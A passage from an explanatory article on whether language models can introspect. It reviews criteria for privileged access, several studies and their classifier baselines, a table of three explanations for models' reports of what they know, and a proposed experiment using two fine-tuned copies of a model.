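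People make a similar mistake in the word-list experiment when they confuse a word they thought of with one they heard. Singh and colleagues show that success on the original test is not enough to prove that models can introspect. They do not rule out introspection, because they accept that a system could monitor its own state without knowing what caused that state.

They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that a report depends on internal states in a way nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is that the model represents something about its own representations. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold would meet the first condition but not the second.

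Some experiments fail even the first condition. In one, researchers sorted prompts into groups by a model's activations, then tested whether the model could learn the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model. In another, models had to predict how strongly they would favour a stored fact over a false claim in the prompt. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did about as well or better.

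Other studies disagree about privileged access. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. According to Singh and colleagues, the first model did predict better, but only after fine-tuning, and it could have made its predictions by running the same computation it would use to act. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to how they will respond, although their performance on one task does not easily carry over to another. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared 21 open models' statements about language with the probabilities they gave to the sentences themselves, and found no evidence of privileged access.

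### Three explanations of a model's report

When a model says it knows or does not know something, it may have access to its stored information, infer the answer from how familiar the question seems, or use a learned way of talking. A single model could do all three. These explanations predict different responses to questions about things that do not exist.

| Explanation | Newly invented term | Rare real term the model has facts about | Seahorse emoji |
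|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Says it knows nothing about it | Says it knows it | Says it knows it, if it has stored people's false memories |
| Inference from familiarity | May say it knows it if the parts are familiar | Often says it does not know it | Says it knows it |
| Learned way of talking | Gives the usual reply to that kind of question | Gives the same reply as for the invented term | Depends on the replies it learned from |

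A model could report its memory of the seahorse emoji accurately and still be wrong about Unicode, as the last column shows. The rare real term is more useful for separating the explanations, because the model has information about it even though it is unfamiliar.

The injection experiments provide the best evidence that a report can depend on something besides the text. But they involve an artificial disturbance, and a model that detects one may not be able to detect a missing fact. Ackerman's models followed misleading clues, and word features succeeded in Xia and colleagues' comparison. Both results fit the idea that models infer what they know from familiarity or difficulty. Learned ways of talking most naturally explain why Gemma produced 4 tip-of-the-tongue reports and Mistral produced 1,468.

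If models do rely on inference, they are not very different from people, whose feelings of knowing also depend partly on how familiar a question is and on what comes to mind. According to *Metacognition* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, information that comes to mind easily is often correct, but in hurried reasoning that ease can make a wrong answer seem right. Inference can therefore produce useful reports, though it is less reliable for invented names with familiar parts.

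Researchers could test whether a model's reports of what it knows depend on the facts it has stored. They would train two copies of the model on documents about the same invented companies, with each name appearing equally often for both copies but each copy learning a different half of the facts. The documents would also mention the missing facts without revealing them, for example by referring to a company's founding but not its year, so that both copies would be equally familiar with the names and topics and would learn the same ways of talking. If each copy's reports matched its own half of the facts better than the other half, the reports would have to depend on what that copy had stored.
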